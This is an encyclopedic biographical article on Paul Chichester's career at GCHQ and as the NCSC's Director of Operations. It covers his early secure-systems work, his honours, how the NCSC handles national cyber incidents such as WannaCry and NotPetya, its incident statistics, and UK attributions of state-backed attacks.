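# Paul Chichester's career at GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre

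## From secure operating systems to GCHQ's first Tech Fellow

Paul Chichester, whom colleagues call "Chich", is a British intelligence officer. He has been Director of Operations of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) since it opened in October 2016, running the response to the country's most serious cyber incidents. Before that he spent about 25 years at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the UK's signals intelligence and cyber agency, in technical and operational jobs that were mostly out of public view.

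On 2 December 2026 GCHQ announced that Chichester is leaving the NCSC post to become the agency's first Tech Fellow. *GCHQ appoints Paul Chichester as first Tech Fellow* (Alexander Martin, 2026), a report for the news site The Record, describes a new senior role for a technical expert who works across GCHQ. The agency wants Chichester to help colleagues with its hardest technical problems and to shape its technology strategy. Anne Keast-Butler, GCHQ's director, cited his experience "in both cyber defence and offence". Large technology companies use the title "fellow" for very senior engineers who advise widely and manage few people. GCHQ may be following that model, though Martin's report mentions neither staff nor budget. The report also gives no handover date, so it does not show whether Chichester has already left the NCSC.

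His successor there is Jonathon Ellison. A WIG (2025) webinar listing gave Ellison's post in December 2025 as the NCSC's Director of National Resilience. According to London Tech Week's undated speaker biography, *Jonathon Ellison OBE*, that work covered the defences of government, critical infrastructure and ordinary businesses, and included Active Cyber Defence, a programme of services that protect many organisations at once. Ellison had earlier been interim Policy Director. On the public evidence, the job passes from an engineer with a background in offensive operations to someone who has worked on resilience and policy, but Ellison's public biography, like most in this field, is short and may leave out a good deal.

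### GCHQ and the NCSC

GCHQ collects intelligence by intercepting communications and other signals, and passes it to the British government, the armed forces and allies. It also protects the country's own systems. It descends from the codebreakers who worked on the German Enigma cipher at Bletchley Park in the Second World War. It employs thousands of people, many at its ring-shaped headquarters in Cheltenham, but keeps the exact number secret. Harding (2025), who wrote *Inside GCHQ* after visiting the headquarters, says the public first learned of the agency in 1976.

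The NCSC is the part of GCHQ that deals with the public. It advises companies, public bodies and individuals on cyber security and coordinates the response to serious attacks. Robert Hannigan, who was director of GCHQ when the centre opened, gives a first-hand account of its creation in *Organising a Government for Cyber*. The paper's summary describes the NCSC as the first national centre to bring government, the intelligence agencies and the private sector into one organisation. It started work on 1 October 2016, and the Queen formally opened it in February 2017. The New Statesman (2020) reported that Lindy Cameron, who became the NCSC's chief executive that year, would answer directly to GCHQ's director.

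This arrangement makes Chichester's title easy to get wrong. Harding introduces him simply as "director of operations" during a visit to GCHQ, and a photograph caption in the same article calls him "GCHQ's head of operations". He directs the NCSC's operations, not GCHQ's. The December announcement reads as a return because Chichester is changing jobs inside one agency.

### The technical career

Chichester's first work was designing and developing secure operating systems "assured to TCSEC Orange Book A1 standards", according to two speaker biographies, both titled *Paul Chichester*, from the National Cyber Security Show and the online events host BigMarker.

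TCSEC stands for Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which the US Department of Defense issued in 1983 and revised in 1985. Its nickname, the Orange Book, comes from the colour of its cover. Evaluators used it to grade how far a buyer could trust a computer to keep secrets separate, for instance by stopping a user with a low security clearance from reading a top secret file on the same machine. The grades ran from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1.

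An A1 system needed no security features beyond those of B3, but its developers had to express the security policy as a mathematical model and prove that the model was consistent. They then wrote a formal specification of the part of the system that enforced the policy and showed that the specification obeyed the model, using formal proof as far as the available tools allowed. They also had to show, less formally, that the code and hardware matched the specification. Another requirement was to use formal methods to search for covert channels, which let a program leak information through something not designed for communication, such as the timing of disk accesses. The developers had to control every change to the design and guard the finished product on its way to the customer, so that nobody could swap in an altered copy. Very few products reached A1. Neither biography names the operating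 system that Chichester worked on or its customer.

Chichester then spent time building the government's penetration testing team, according to BigMarker's biography; the other biography doesn't mention this. Penetration testers attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. A single government team could never test every department's systems. The biography next lists Chichester's work with industry on the CHECK scheme, which helped by having GCHQ's information security arm approve private companies to test government systems. Approved companies must follow an agreed method and use security-cleared staff who have passed set examinations, so that a department without its own experts can have some confidence in the tests it buys. The NCSC inherited the scheme in 2016. In November 2026 it also announced a Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme, in which trusted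 providers test critical organisations by imitating a real attacker, a broader exercise than the usual penetration test.

According to the same biography, Chichester led research teams on vulnerabilities (flaws in software or its configuration that an attacker can use) and intrusion detection (recognising from network traffic or system records that an attacker has got in). The biography gives no dates for these jobs and may not list them in chronological order.

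The first historically significant event in his career was Moonlight Maze, the American investigators' name for a long series of intrusions in the late 1990s into computers at the Pentagon, NASA, the US Department of Energy, and universities and laboratories that worked with them. The intruders took large amounts of unclassified but sensitive material, and the investigators traced the activity to Russia. It was among the first known cases of one state spying on another at scale through computer networks. The intruders relayed some of their traffic through a compromised server in London. The server's owner, working with the Metropolitan Police and the FBI, left the machine running and recorded the intruders' activity.

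Chichester's role in the case is unknown. The National Cyber Security Show's biography describes him as "involved in every major UK Government cyber investigation" from Moonlight Maze onwards, while BigMarker's places him "at the forefront" of every such investigation for nearly 20 years. "Involved" is the weaker claim and the safer one to repeat, but neither biography lists the cases.

Chichester's posts just before the NCSC are more certain, at least in their order. He was Deputy Director for Cyber Defence Operations, then Technical Director for GCHQ's Cyber Operations. This move fits a career in both defence and attack. The National Cyber Security Show's biography describes his career as spanning GCHQ's "intelligence, security and effects missions". "Effects" is the trade's word for operations that disrupt or damage an adversary's systems rather than watch them. No public source names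 an effects operation in which he took part. At some point he was also one of GCHQ's Heads of Profession, responsible for developing its existing specialists and bringing in new ones, though BigMarker's biography is again the only source. This role seems the closest precedent in his career for the Tech Fellow post, since both concerned technical expertise across the agency more than any single team.

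He then helped to set up the NCSC. An NCSC press release, reprinted as Wired-Gov's *NCSC Director scoops prestigious cyber award* (2021), names Chichester as a central figure in its creation. An interview with Ciaran Martin, the centre's founding chief executive, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Q&A* is better evidence because Martin was speaking freely as an individual. Asked to choose a dream team, he picked the one he had led at the NCSC, with Chichester as "ops leader" alongside Ian Levy, the technical expert. Martin also recalled coming to GCHQ after the Edward Snowden disclosures with no technical background, and sitting with Levy and Chichester. As Chichester's former boss, Martin is hardly neutral, but his account confirms, from outside the speaker biographies, that Chichester was part of the founding leadership.

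### When he started

None of these sources gives the year Chichester joined, which is normal for the work. Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force*, explains that Britain has a formal process, called avowal, for publicly identifying intelligence officers. James Babbage, the force's first commander, had been at GCHQ for nearly 30 years before he was avowed in 2023. When an officer's name becomes public late in a career, the biography tends to be written all at once for a conference programme and to cover the early decades in a sentence or two.

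The sources give Chichester's length of service, so we can estimate when he started if we can date the page. Four more pages help with this estimate. One is an event notice from The SASIG, a British cyber security forum, for "Thursday 28 January". That date fell on a Thursday in 2016 and 2021, but the notice places Chichester at the NCSC, which did not exist in January 2016, so the year must be 2021. Another is the delegate brochure of CYBERUK (2022), the government's annual cyber security conference. The other two are from the training company SANS, which published the profile *Paul Chichester* and a page for its *Cyber Leaders Podcast*.

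| Source | Date of the page | Length of service given | Start this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SASIG | January 2021 | over 30 years | before January 1991 |
| Wired-Gov | September 2021 | more than 25 years | before September 1996 |
| CYBERUK | 2022 | over 25 years | before 1997 |
| SANS, profile | after June 2024 | over 25 years | before about 1999 |
| Harding | August 2025 | 35 years | about 1990 |
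| SANS, podcast | November 2025 | more than 30 years | before November 1995 |
| Alexander Martin | December 2026 | 25 years before the NCSC | about 1991 |

Chichester is credited with over 30 years' service in January 2021 and over 25 in 2022. Both can be true, since 31 years is also over 25, but organisers were probably still copying an old text in 2022. BigMarker's undated version, which also has "over 25 years", gives the NCSC's launch as "the 1st October last 2016", as though someone had added the year to a sentence first written within twelve months of the launch. Twenty-five years before 2016 or 2017 is 1991 or 1992.

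The best estimate is therefore that Chichester began in about 1990. This is an inference based mainly on Harding's figure of 35 years and the SASIG notice. Alexander Martin's figure of 25 years agrees with them, but it refers specifically to cyber roles and may have been copied from the old biography. That date also fits the A1 work, because the Orange Book was still in use in 1990.

The SASIG notice and the National Cyber Security Show's biography share whole phrases, including the claim about Moonlight Maze and the statement that Chichester led the creation of a "wide suite of operational capabilities". They are almost certainly edits of one original, which Chichester or his office presumably supplied, so counting them as separate sources would overstate the evidence.

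### Two honours, three descriptions

The state has honoured Chichester twice. He became a Member of the Order of the British Empire (MBE) in the New Year Honours of 2005. His biographies link the award to "ground-breaking" work in cyber operations, but The London Gazette's *Supplement No. 1* (2004), dated 31 December 2004, lists him only as "Paul Richard Chichester, First Secretary, Foreign and Commonwealth Office". The entry appears in the Diplomatic Service and Overseas List, among those for teachers, consuls and charity workers. Unlike most entries there, it does not state the service that earned the honour.

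First Secretary is a diplomatic rank, so a reader relying only on the Gazette would take Chichester for a diplomat. GCHQ answers to the Foreign Secretary, which probably explains the heading. The evidence that this entry refers to the NCSC director is his full name and the 2024 honours, which list the same name with "M.B.E." after it.

In June 2024 Chichester became a Companion of the Order of St Michael and St George (CMG), an honour the government gives mainly for service overseas or in foreign affairs. Two official lists published within a day of each other describe the award differently. The London Gazette's *Birthday Honours List* (2024) places him at the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, without naming his job, and cites services to national security. The government's web page, *The King's Birthday Honours 2024 Overseas and International List* (2024), lists him as "National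 Cyber Security Centre, Director Operations" and cites services to cyber security.

The Gazette's wording also leaves Chichester's grade unclear. It describes him as "Director, General". Without the comma, this would be Director General, a very senior civil service grade. The New Statesman described the post of NCSC chief executive as a director-general appointment in 2020, so treating the comma as a misprint would put Chichester on the same grade as the head of his own organisation. That could be true, but a stray comma is poor evidence for it, and the web page gives no grade.

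Another name on the 2024 list suggests why the two versions differ. Both list Blaise Metreweli, then a senior officer in the foreign intelligence service MI6 and later its chief, as a Director General at the Foreign Office, for services to British foreign policy. Metreweli's employment by MI6 was still secret in June 2024, but the web page could name Chichester's employer because it had been public for years.

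## What the Director of Operations does in a national cyber incident

The Director of Operations runs the NCSC's response to nationally significant incidents and makes sure that government understands and can counter the states and criminals behind them. In *Diary of a cyber attack*, an NHS England podcast episode, Chichester said the role was "really looking at managing national incidents" and at understanding the threat. He probably recorded the episode between June 2024, when he received an honour mentioned in the guest notes, and September 2025, when NHS England last edited the page.

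Incident response and intelligence belong together because responders learn what an attacker can do by investigating a break-in, while intelligence can show who the attacker is and what they want. In *NATO speech*, Chichester (2017) said access to intelligence was part of the reason for putting the NCSC inside GCHQ. The Director of Operations counters threats mostly by getting descriptions of attacks to the people who can defend against them. The National Cyber Force, which GCHQ runs jointly with the Ministry of Defence, carries out operations against attackers' own systems.

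For about the first two years, John Noble also worked on incidents, as the NCSC's Director of Incident Management. He retired in 2018 and, according to a biography from the security company Sophos, led the response to nearly 800 significant incidents. Chichester told NATO that the centre had dealt with over 600 in its first year, so Noble's total must cover most of the incidents during his time there. Noble probably ran the response day to day while Chichester had charge of operations more widely, including the work on threats. This is an inference, because no public document sets out the split or shows whether Noble reported to Chichester. For the period until 2018, it is therefore safer to credit Chichester with a share in the response than with sole command.

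### How an incident reaches the NCSC

Most cases start when the victim reports the incident through the NCSC's website. The Record's *Cyber incident reports hit ‘all-time high,’ warns UK NCSC* describes these reports as voluntary, so the centre knows only about incidents that organisations report or that it finds itself. According to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026), the centre received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026, 337 of which needed help from its incident team.

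The NCSC sometimes learns of a compromise before the victim does. Its Early Warning service checks threat information against the internet addresses that organisations have registered with it, and in the same year it alerted 8,500 of them to signs of a suspected compromise. In a serious case, someone has to phone the organisation. Chichester said in the podcast that this is usually the first time anyone on the team has spoken to the organisation, and that the caller tries to establish trust quickly, for instance by mentioning a colleague they both know or pointing to the NCSC's website.

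Warning a victim by phone can go wrong. Mike Fell, who runs cyber operations at NHS England and hosted the podcast, recalled that his team once rang an organisation to warn it of an attack in progress. The staff replied that they knew about it and that it was a penetration test, and his team had to explain that it was not a test the organisation had commissioned. Victims also have reason to doubt a stranger on the phone, because scammers pretend to be from the NCSC. The NCSC's website has a page on how to spot them.

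### The severity scale

The incident team then decides how serious the case is, using a scale of six categories that the NCSC and law enforcement have shared since April 2018. Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks* explains who leads the response at the lower levels, and TechRadar's *UK hit by record-breaking four 'nationally significant' cyberattacks each week* gives part of the definition of Category 2.

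| Category | Name | Typical effect | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services, or harm to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or deaths | Ministers set the strategy and the NCSC coordinates across government |
| 2 | Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, much of the population or the economy | NCSC |
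| 3 | Significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or on local or wider government, or a considerable risk to central government or essential services | NCSC |
| 4 | Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation, or a considerable risk to a large one | NCSC or law enforcement |
| 5 | Moderate | Attack on a small organisation, or early signs of one on a larger organisation | Law enforcement |
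| 6 | Localised | Attack on an individual, or early signs of one on a small or medium-sized business | Local police |

Incidents in the top three categories count as nationally significant, as Infosecurity Magazine explained in its coverage of the 2025 figures. Insurance Times defines the whole group with the wording of Category 3, which is only the minimum for inclusion. Incidents in the group vary widely in severity. A ransomware attack on one county council could qualify, and so would a failure of the electricity grid.

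The definitions depend on harm to the country, not technical difficulty, so a simple attack on an important company can rank very high. Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from the 2025 attack. According to The Next Web, the NCSC said the attack contributed to the British economy's weak growth that autumn, which was 0.1% in the third quarter.

### When the NCSC steps in

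When Fell asked what makes an incident a matter for the NCSC rather than a local team, Chichester said the main test is the scale of the impact, whether that means disrupted services or the amount of stolen data. The number of organisations involved also matters, as does the victim's own capacity, since an organisation may be critical to the country but lack the people or experience to handle a major attack. The NCSC may leave an incident to the affected sector if that sector can deal with it alone. It takes a role when the effects could cascade into other sectors, or when several parts of government have to act together.

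The other reason to join a response is to learn from it. If an attacker tries a new technique in one sector, the NCSC wants to understand it and warn the rest. The severity scale doesn't include this criterion, so the team's caseload must include some incidents that were more instructive than harmful. This is also the clearest link between the two halves of Chichester's job, because the NCSC uses its response to one victim to warn others. He said the NCSC's technical director for incident management gives a talk at CYBERUK each year on the previous year's more innovative attacks, though the centre limits what it says publicly in case other attackers copy them.

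### The first day and the following fortnight

Chichester says that when a new incident arrives, the director does little of the technical work and is concerned first with whether the team can last. Everyone wants to help, including people who call in from holiday, and somebody has to turn them down because the team will need them in two days. The director plans how the response will look after 48 and 72 hours, then after seven and 14 days.

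He also has to consider priorities, because the NCSC is normally dealing with tens of incidents at once and a new one may take people away from cases already under way. Chichester said the emotional pressure is different at national level because "it's not our systems". Tim Carr, a senior incident manager at NHS England, spoke on the same programme of dread at the start of an incident and of thinking about patients on the wards.

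When deciding what to tell the public, Chichester has a member of the communications team in the room who starts from the position that the NCSC will publish everything, so colleagues have to argue for keeping something back. He said that nearly all his regrets were about occasions when he had not been transparent. He makes an exception for weak evidence, such as an early guess at who is responsible, because a story that keeps changing damages public trust. If an account is likely to change, he thinks officials should say so. His position is unusual for someone with a career in secret intelligence, and the podcast includes no case against which to check it, but it fits the purpose of the NCSC, which depends on voluntary reports and so needs the public to know that it exists and to trust it.

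### What it leaves to others

The NCSC cannot arrest anyone, but it supports the National Crime Agency and police forces, which investigate the criminals and try to disrupt them. It also relies on the government departments responsible for each sector. In 2017 Chichester gave the example of the Treasury for financial services. In the health service, NHS England's own security operations centre is often the first to contact a hospital.

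Private companies do much of the technical work, because a breach can take weeks or months to investigate and repair, and no government team could stay that long with every victim. Under the Cyber Incident Response scheme, the NCSC approves companies that have shown they can do this work. The victim hires one of them and, if the victim agrees, the NCSC tells that company what it knows about the attacker. The scheme resembles CHECK, another scheme, which Chichester had worked on years earlier.

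The victim remains responsible for its own systems, staff and customers, and Chichester sees this as the weak point. He thinks companies have become reasonably good at the technical response but have seldom practised the human one, such as deciding what to tell staff or who will speak to the press. He advised every organisation to assume that an attack will eventually succeed and to rehearse for it, since board members who think they know what to do often find an exercise harder than expected. His remark that the most capable organisations in the world still have incidents is a fair reason for this advice, but it also protects the NCSC from the charge that each new incident is the NCSC's failure.

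### WannaCry

The NCSC's first major test came on Friday 12 May 2017, seven months after it opened, when WannaCry spread around the world and into the NHS. WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone clicking on anything. It exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had fixed that March, encrypted the files on each machine it reached and demanded payment in bitcoin.

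NHS England declared a major incident at 4pm that day, according to an October 2017 investigation by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament. The auditors found that at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts were disrupted and 595 general practices were infected. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at over 19,000. The health department estimated the cost at £92 million, more than three quarters of it for restoring and improving computer systems, according to the New Statesman.

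Chichester described the NCSC's response in his NATO speech that same month. The centre began its standard response when the news broke on the Friday afternoon, which suggests that it had no earlier warning of its own. Reports in the first few hours conflicted about how the attack had started and how it was spreading. Over 60 people at GCHQ and the NCSC worked through the weekend, revising their technical analysis, helping the NHS and writing guidance for everyone else, aiming to get public services running again by Monday morning. They only partly succeeded, since the NHS was still cancelling appointments the following week.

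Chichester then said that if the NCSC had not already existed, the exercise to identify lessons from WannaCry "would have said we needed one". He was a director defending a young organisation before an audience of allies, so the claim needs testing against what happened.

A private researcher, rather than the NCSC, did the most to slow the worm. Before encrypting anything, WannaCry tried to contact a long, meaningless web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who worked for an American security company, noticed that the address was unregistered and registered it. New copies of the worm then got an answer and shut down, although machines whose files were already encrypted stayed locked. The NCSC quickly recognised the value of Hutchins's work and published his account of the discovery on its website the next day.

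The NHS's communications fit Chichester's claim less well. The National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan for a cyber attack but had never tested it locally, so it was unclear at first who should lead. Local organisations reported the attack to several bodies, including the police. Many had lost their email or switched it off as a precaution, so staff used telephones and WhatsApp instead. Fell said in the podcast that some of the harm came from organisations disconnecting themselves from the internet because no one was giving them reliable information.

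These were mostly failures inside the health service, but they happened while a national centre was working at full capacity. Chichester predicted what a review would have recommended, and a review of such a confused response might well have called for a central coordinator. But WannaCry is much weaker evidence that the NCSC, as it stood in May 2017, made a large difference to the outcome, because its advice could reach hospitals only if the NHS had a working way to pass it on. Fell believes communication is far better now, and credits central national teams and more than £350 million spent on health cyber security since the attack. He runs one of those teams, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but he was also open about how badly things went in 2017.

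### NotPetya and ransomware

NotPetya followed in June 2017. Attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread through the networks of international companies. It was designed to destroy data but looked like ransomware, and victims who paid did not get their files back. The British government later blamed the Russian military. Chichester uses the case to explain why the NCSC exists. He says an attack aimed at Ukraine touched "pretty much every sector" in the UK, so no single department could have managed it. The best-known UK victims were multinationals such as the advertising group WPP and the consumer goods company Reckitt Benckiser, so he may overstate the domestic damage, but his point about coordination holds even if fewer sectors were hit.

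Real ransomware has taken up more of his time since. In the podcast, Chichester called it the most pressing threat to the UK because it is indiscriminate and people feel its effects at once. He said gangs used to encrypt a victim's data and sell back the key, but an organisation with good backups could refuse to pay. Some gangs now skip the encryption, steal the data and threaten to publish it, which backups can't prevent. He admitted to a "grudging respect" for this inventiveness and thought criminals often innovate faster than states. He also worried about the theft of personal data held by the health service, because such data attracts hostile states as well as criminals.

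### Counting the incidents

The NCSC has published incident figures every year, but they don't form a single series. The 600 or so incidents in the first year (590 in the centre's first annual review) were "significant incidents" under a system that predates the six categories. For 2019–20, *Annual Review 2020* (2020) counted 723 attacks with nearly 1,200 victims, so one incident can involve several organisations. Later reviews emphasise nationally significant incidents. The recent figures for highly significant incidents come from Advania's *NCSC annual review 2025*, a post on an IT company's forum.

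| Period | Incidents the NCSC handled | Nationally significant | Of which highly significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, 2016–17 | about 600 | not given | not given |
| 2019–20 | 723 | not given | not given |
| 2022–23 | 371 | 62 | 4 |
| 2023–24 | 430 | 89 | 12 |
| 2024–25 | 429 | 204 | 18 |
| 2025–26 | 337 | 80 | not given |

The number of cases the NCSC counted as needing its team roughly halved between 2020 and 2023, probably because it had become stricter about which ones qualified. The Record reported that victims sent in 2,005 reports in 2022–23, 64% more than in the year before, so attacks had hardly become rarer.

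Nationally significant incidents rose from 89 to 204 in 2024–25, a 129% increase that made headlines. *Briefly* gives the rise as 48%, which must be a mistake, because 48% is the share of that year's 429 incidents that were nationally significant. In *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, a comment for the defence think tank RUSI, Jarnecki (2025) pointed to the 50% rise in highly significant incidents and doubted that British strategy was working fast enough.

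A year later the number of nationally significant incidents had fallen by about 60%, to 80. The coverage of the November 2026 review doesn't explain the drop. There may have been fewer serious attacks, or the NCSC may have classified them differently. The number can also vary sharply because one flaw in a popular product can lead to several incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber-Attacks Surge as Threats Hit Harder, Warns NCSC* attributes six of the nationally significant incidents in the 2024 review to two newly discovered flaws in network equipment from Cisco and Palo Alto Networks.

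Alexander Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that, despite the lower figure, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne launched the review with a warning of many more incidents to come. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* gives a higher count of over 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the 12 months to May 2026, about three quarters of them linked to hostile states. The two counts cover different, overlapping periods, but together they imply that many attacks on critical infrastructure never reach the nationally significant level, perhaps because defenders catch them early.

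### Tired responders

Chichester said in the podcast that there seems to be "less downtime than ever before". Incident teams used to work very hard for a while and then recover. Now the next incident tends to arrive before they have rested, and he thinks individuals and organisations are finding it harder to build up their strength. The totals don't obviously support him, since the NCSC handled far more incidents in 2019–20 than in any of the recent years in the table. But highly significant incidents, which can each occupy a large team for weeks, rose from 4 to 18 in the two years to August 2025, roughly when he was speaking.

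Carr described the same pressure in the NHS. His team often has no time to review one incident before the next begins, so it keeps a running spreadsheet of what went badly and well, and returns to it when things are quieter.

Chichester recommends removing the causes that have hardly changed since WannaCry, above all missing software updates and weak passwords. The latest figures give some support for this. The Next Web reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in 2025–26 began in one of four familiar ways: an attack on an internet-facing system, a phishing message, the misuse of a valid account, or entry through remote access services.

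## Speeches, conferences and statements about hostile states

Chichester began speaking in public after about 25 years of secret work, largely because the NCSC can't install other people's updates or change their passwords and has to persuade them to do it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#CyberThreat18* (2018), he told a conference in London that the centre concentrates more on what it tells and shares than on what it knows. He presented this as a key difference from the years before 2016, when several departments each handled part of cyber security and companies did not know which one to approach.

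Chichester's example was Turla, an espionage group that Western governments have since tied to the FSB, Russia's security service. The NCSC published a report on the group that January. Turla changed its tactics within a couple of weeks, so the NCSC published another. He said he planned to do this on a much larger scale.

As head of operations, Chichester was a natural choice to present such work because he could describe attacks that his own teams had handled. Many of his colleagues were not fully named in public. The NCSC's *CYBERUK 2021 ONLINE Agenda* (2021) lists its technical director for incident management only as "Harry" and another member of the incident team as "Dan", but gives the full names of Chichester and other senior staff.

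Chichester's public statements reveal more of his own opinions in some settings than in others. In speeches he normally represents the NCSC or the government, but he can choose his examples and say when an opinion is his own. Unscripted interviews reveal more because he has to answer questions on the spot, although the journalist decides what to print. Quotations in press releases reveal the least. Press officers usually draft them for an official to approve, so they are good evidence of the NCSC's position but not of what Chichester would say unprompted.

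### The NATO keynote

On 17 October 2017 Chichester gave a keynote "on behalf of the United Kingdom" at NATO's annual cyber security conference in Mons, Belgium. He began by acknowledging that the British government had spent £860 million on cyber security between 2010 and 2015 and had come to understand the threats well, but had decided that this was not enough because adversaries were multiplying and technology was changing fast. It then committed another £1.9 billion and set up the NCSC. He spent most of the speech arguing that even a well-funded national centre cannot work alone.

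He said the NCSC treated companies as "mission partners", where government had traditionally seen them as suppliers or victims. Through Industry 100, a scheme launched that February, it aimed to bring about 100 people from the private sector into its London headquarters. Some would help analyse threats, and others could help write guidance for industries they knew. He also mentioned reports the NCSC had produced with companies, including one on APT10, a group that broke into firms that run other organisations' IT. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", researchers' label for skilled hacking groups, usually state-backed, that pursue their targets over long periods.

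He argued to the allies that each NATO member saw the threat from a different angle and held only some of the means to respond. He wanted members to share the technical details of an attack as soon as they saw it, not days or weeks later, along with their judgement of its strategic meaning. Speed matters because an attacker may use the same server or malicious program against several countries, and the details lose their value once the attacker switches to something else, as Turla soon did.

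Chichester then repeated an offer that Michael Fallon, the Defence Secretary, had made in June. The UK was ready to be among the first members to offer NATO operations its full range of cyber capabilities, including offensive ones. Chichester compared this with the stationing of British troops in Estonia. Under the arrangement NATO later adopted, a country that makes such an offer carries out the cyber operation itself, so it keeps control of its secret tools.

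Nearly all of this was government policy, including a promise to deepen security cooperation with the European Union as the UK prepared to leave it. Chichester waited until the end to give what he called "very much my personal view", that NATO can and must play a central role in defending democracies and critical infrastructure. This differed little from the official position. The NCSC put the same appeal at the top of its own summary of the speech. Two days later Rose Gottemoeller, NATO's deputy secretary general, told the conference that the alliance had to be as effective in cyberspace as in the physical world, according to NCIA's *NATO Deputy Secretary General attends Cyber Security Conference* (2017). But NATO's members had agreed that each was responsible for protecting its own national networks, so "must" went a little further than the common position, which may be why he called the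 view personal.

### CYBERUK and other events

The NCSC hosts CYBERUK, a conference for officials, companies and researchers. The CYBERUK brochure for 2022 lists its aims as stronger partnerships, common standards and new ideas. Innovation WM's *CYBERUK* (2022) gives the earlier venues as Liverpool in 2017, Manchester in 2018 and Glasgow in 2019. Because of the pandemic, delegates did not meet in person again until May 2022.

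Chichester was listed for three sessions at the online conference of May 2021. On the first morning, the agenda had him talking with, and perhaps interviewing, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, chief executive of the American software company SolarWinds. Attackers had hidden malicious code in an update to one of the company's products and used it to get into some of its customers' networks. The UK had blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for this the month before. Putting the head of a compromised company on the main stage fits what Chichester had told NATO about treating companies as partners. He was also due to join a panel that morning with Lindy Cameron and Ian Levy, then the NCSC's chief executive and technical director, and another on emerging trends the next afternoon.

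In 2022 the CYBERUK conference moved to Newport in Wales, with about 200 speakers. Its brochure lists Chichester as one of four plenary chairs, with Cameron, Levy and Chris Ensor, who ran the NCSC's work on skills. The programme for the first day gives the plenaries to other people, so he presumably chaired on the second. A chair mostly introduces speakers and asks questions, so the role is better evidence of his standing in the NCSC than of his opinions.

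He also spoke at other organisations' events. In October 2019 he addressed Virus Bulletin, a conference for people who study malicious software. The abstract of his *Keynote address* (2019) describes the talk as a closer look at the NCSC's incidents, "the majority of which never make the public domain", although the centre shares a good deal about how attackers work. On 28 January 2021 he spent 45 minutes in conversation with Martin Smith, the founder of the security forum The SASIG.

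That September the National Cyber Awards named Chichester "Cyber Citizen of the Year". The awards recognise contributions to innovation, reducing online crime and protecting the public, and the other winners came from government, industry, the police and universities. Wired-Gov reprinted his response, in which he called cyber security "a collective effort". The NCSC's announcement gives no specific reason for his award.

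### An interview in late 2024

Chichester was more specific when he answered questions for Computer Weekly's *Russia focuses cyber attacks on Ukraine rather than West despite rising tension*. The US and the UK had just allowed Ukraine to fire long-range missiles at targets inside Russia, and many people expected Russia to retaliate with cyber attacks. Chichester said Russia had not used them as a tactical response to Western military support. Russian cyber activity had been high since the invasion, but its main purpose was still to help Russian forces on the battlefield. Ciaran Martin, who could by then speak freely, agreed that the predicted campaign against the West had not happened.

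He was more tentative about Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American telephone companies and gained access to some calls and messages. "We're still learning what that threat is," he said, adding that it appeared to focus on the US but that the NCSC would keep looking for British victims. In August 2025 the NCSC and its allies described a global Chinese campaign that overlapped with Salt Typhoon and included activity in the UK.

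His advice to telephone companies has held up better. He recommended separating the systems that carry customers' traffic from those that engineers use to manage the network, so that an intruder in one cannot easily take control of the other. A company can do this without knowing how the next attack will work. No press release quoting him goes into this much technical detail.

### Press statements on state attacks

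Attribution is a government's statement of who it judges to be behind a cyber attack. Chichester said in 2018 that it would "always be a ministerial and political decision", made possible by the NCSC's analysis. Its analysts compare the attackers' tools, servers and targets with earlier cases and secret intelligence, then say how confident they are. Ministers decide whether to publish the result and whether to add sanctions or a diplomatic protest. If they publish it, the NCSC often issues a technical advisory at the same time, and its press release quotes a senior official, who for years was often Chichester.

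| Date | Whom the UK named | What the attackers did | What Chichester asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2020 | APT29, part of Russian intelligence | Targeted organisations developing coronavirus vaccines | Organisations should read the NCSC's advice and defend their networks |
| 7 December 2023 | Star Blizzard, a group under the FSB's Centre 18 | Targeted politicians, journalists and campaign groups, and leaked some stolen documents | People and bodies important to democracy should improve their security |
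| 25 March 2024 | Chinese state-affiliated groups, including APT31 | Broke into the Electoral Commission and scouted parliamentarians' accounts | Everyone involved in democratic processes should follow the NCSC's advice |
| September 2024 | Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russian military intelligence | Attacked organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere, using the destructive program WhisperGate in Ukraine | Organisations should follow the advisory's guidance |
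| May 2025 | Unit 26165 of the GRU | Targeted logistics and technology firms, including some delivering aid to Ukraine | Organisations should learn about the threat and follow the advice |
| 7 April 2026 | APT28, which is Unit 26165 | Took over internet routers to steal passwords | Organisations should learn the techniques and follow the advice |

Chichester used his strongest language about the vaccine case. PoliticsHome quoted him condemning "despicable attacks" on people working against the pandemic and saying that protecting the health sector was the NCSC's top priority. The NCSC's *Advisory APT29 targets COVID-19 vaccine development* (2020) gave practical help by describing two malicious programs, WellMess and WellMail, that nobody had publicly linked to APT29 before.

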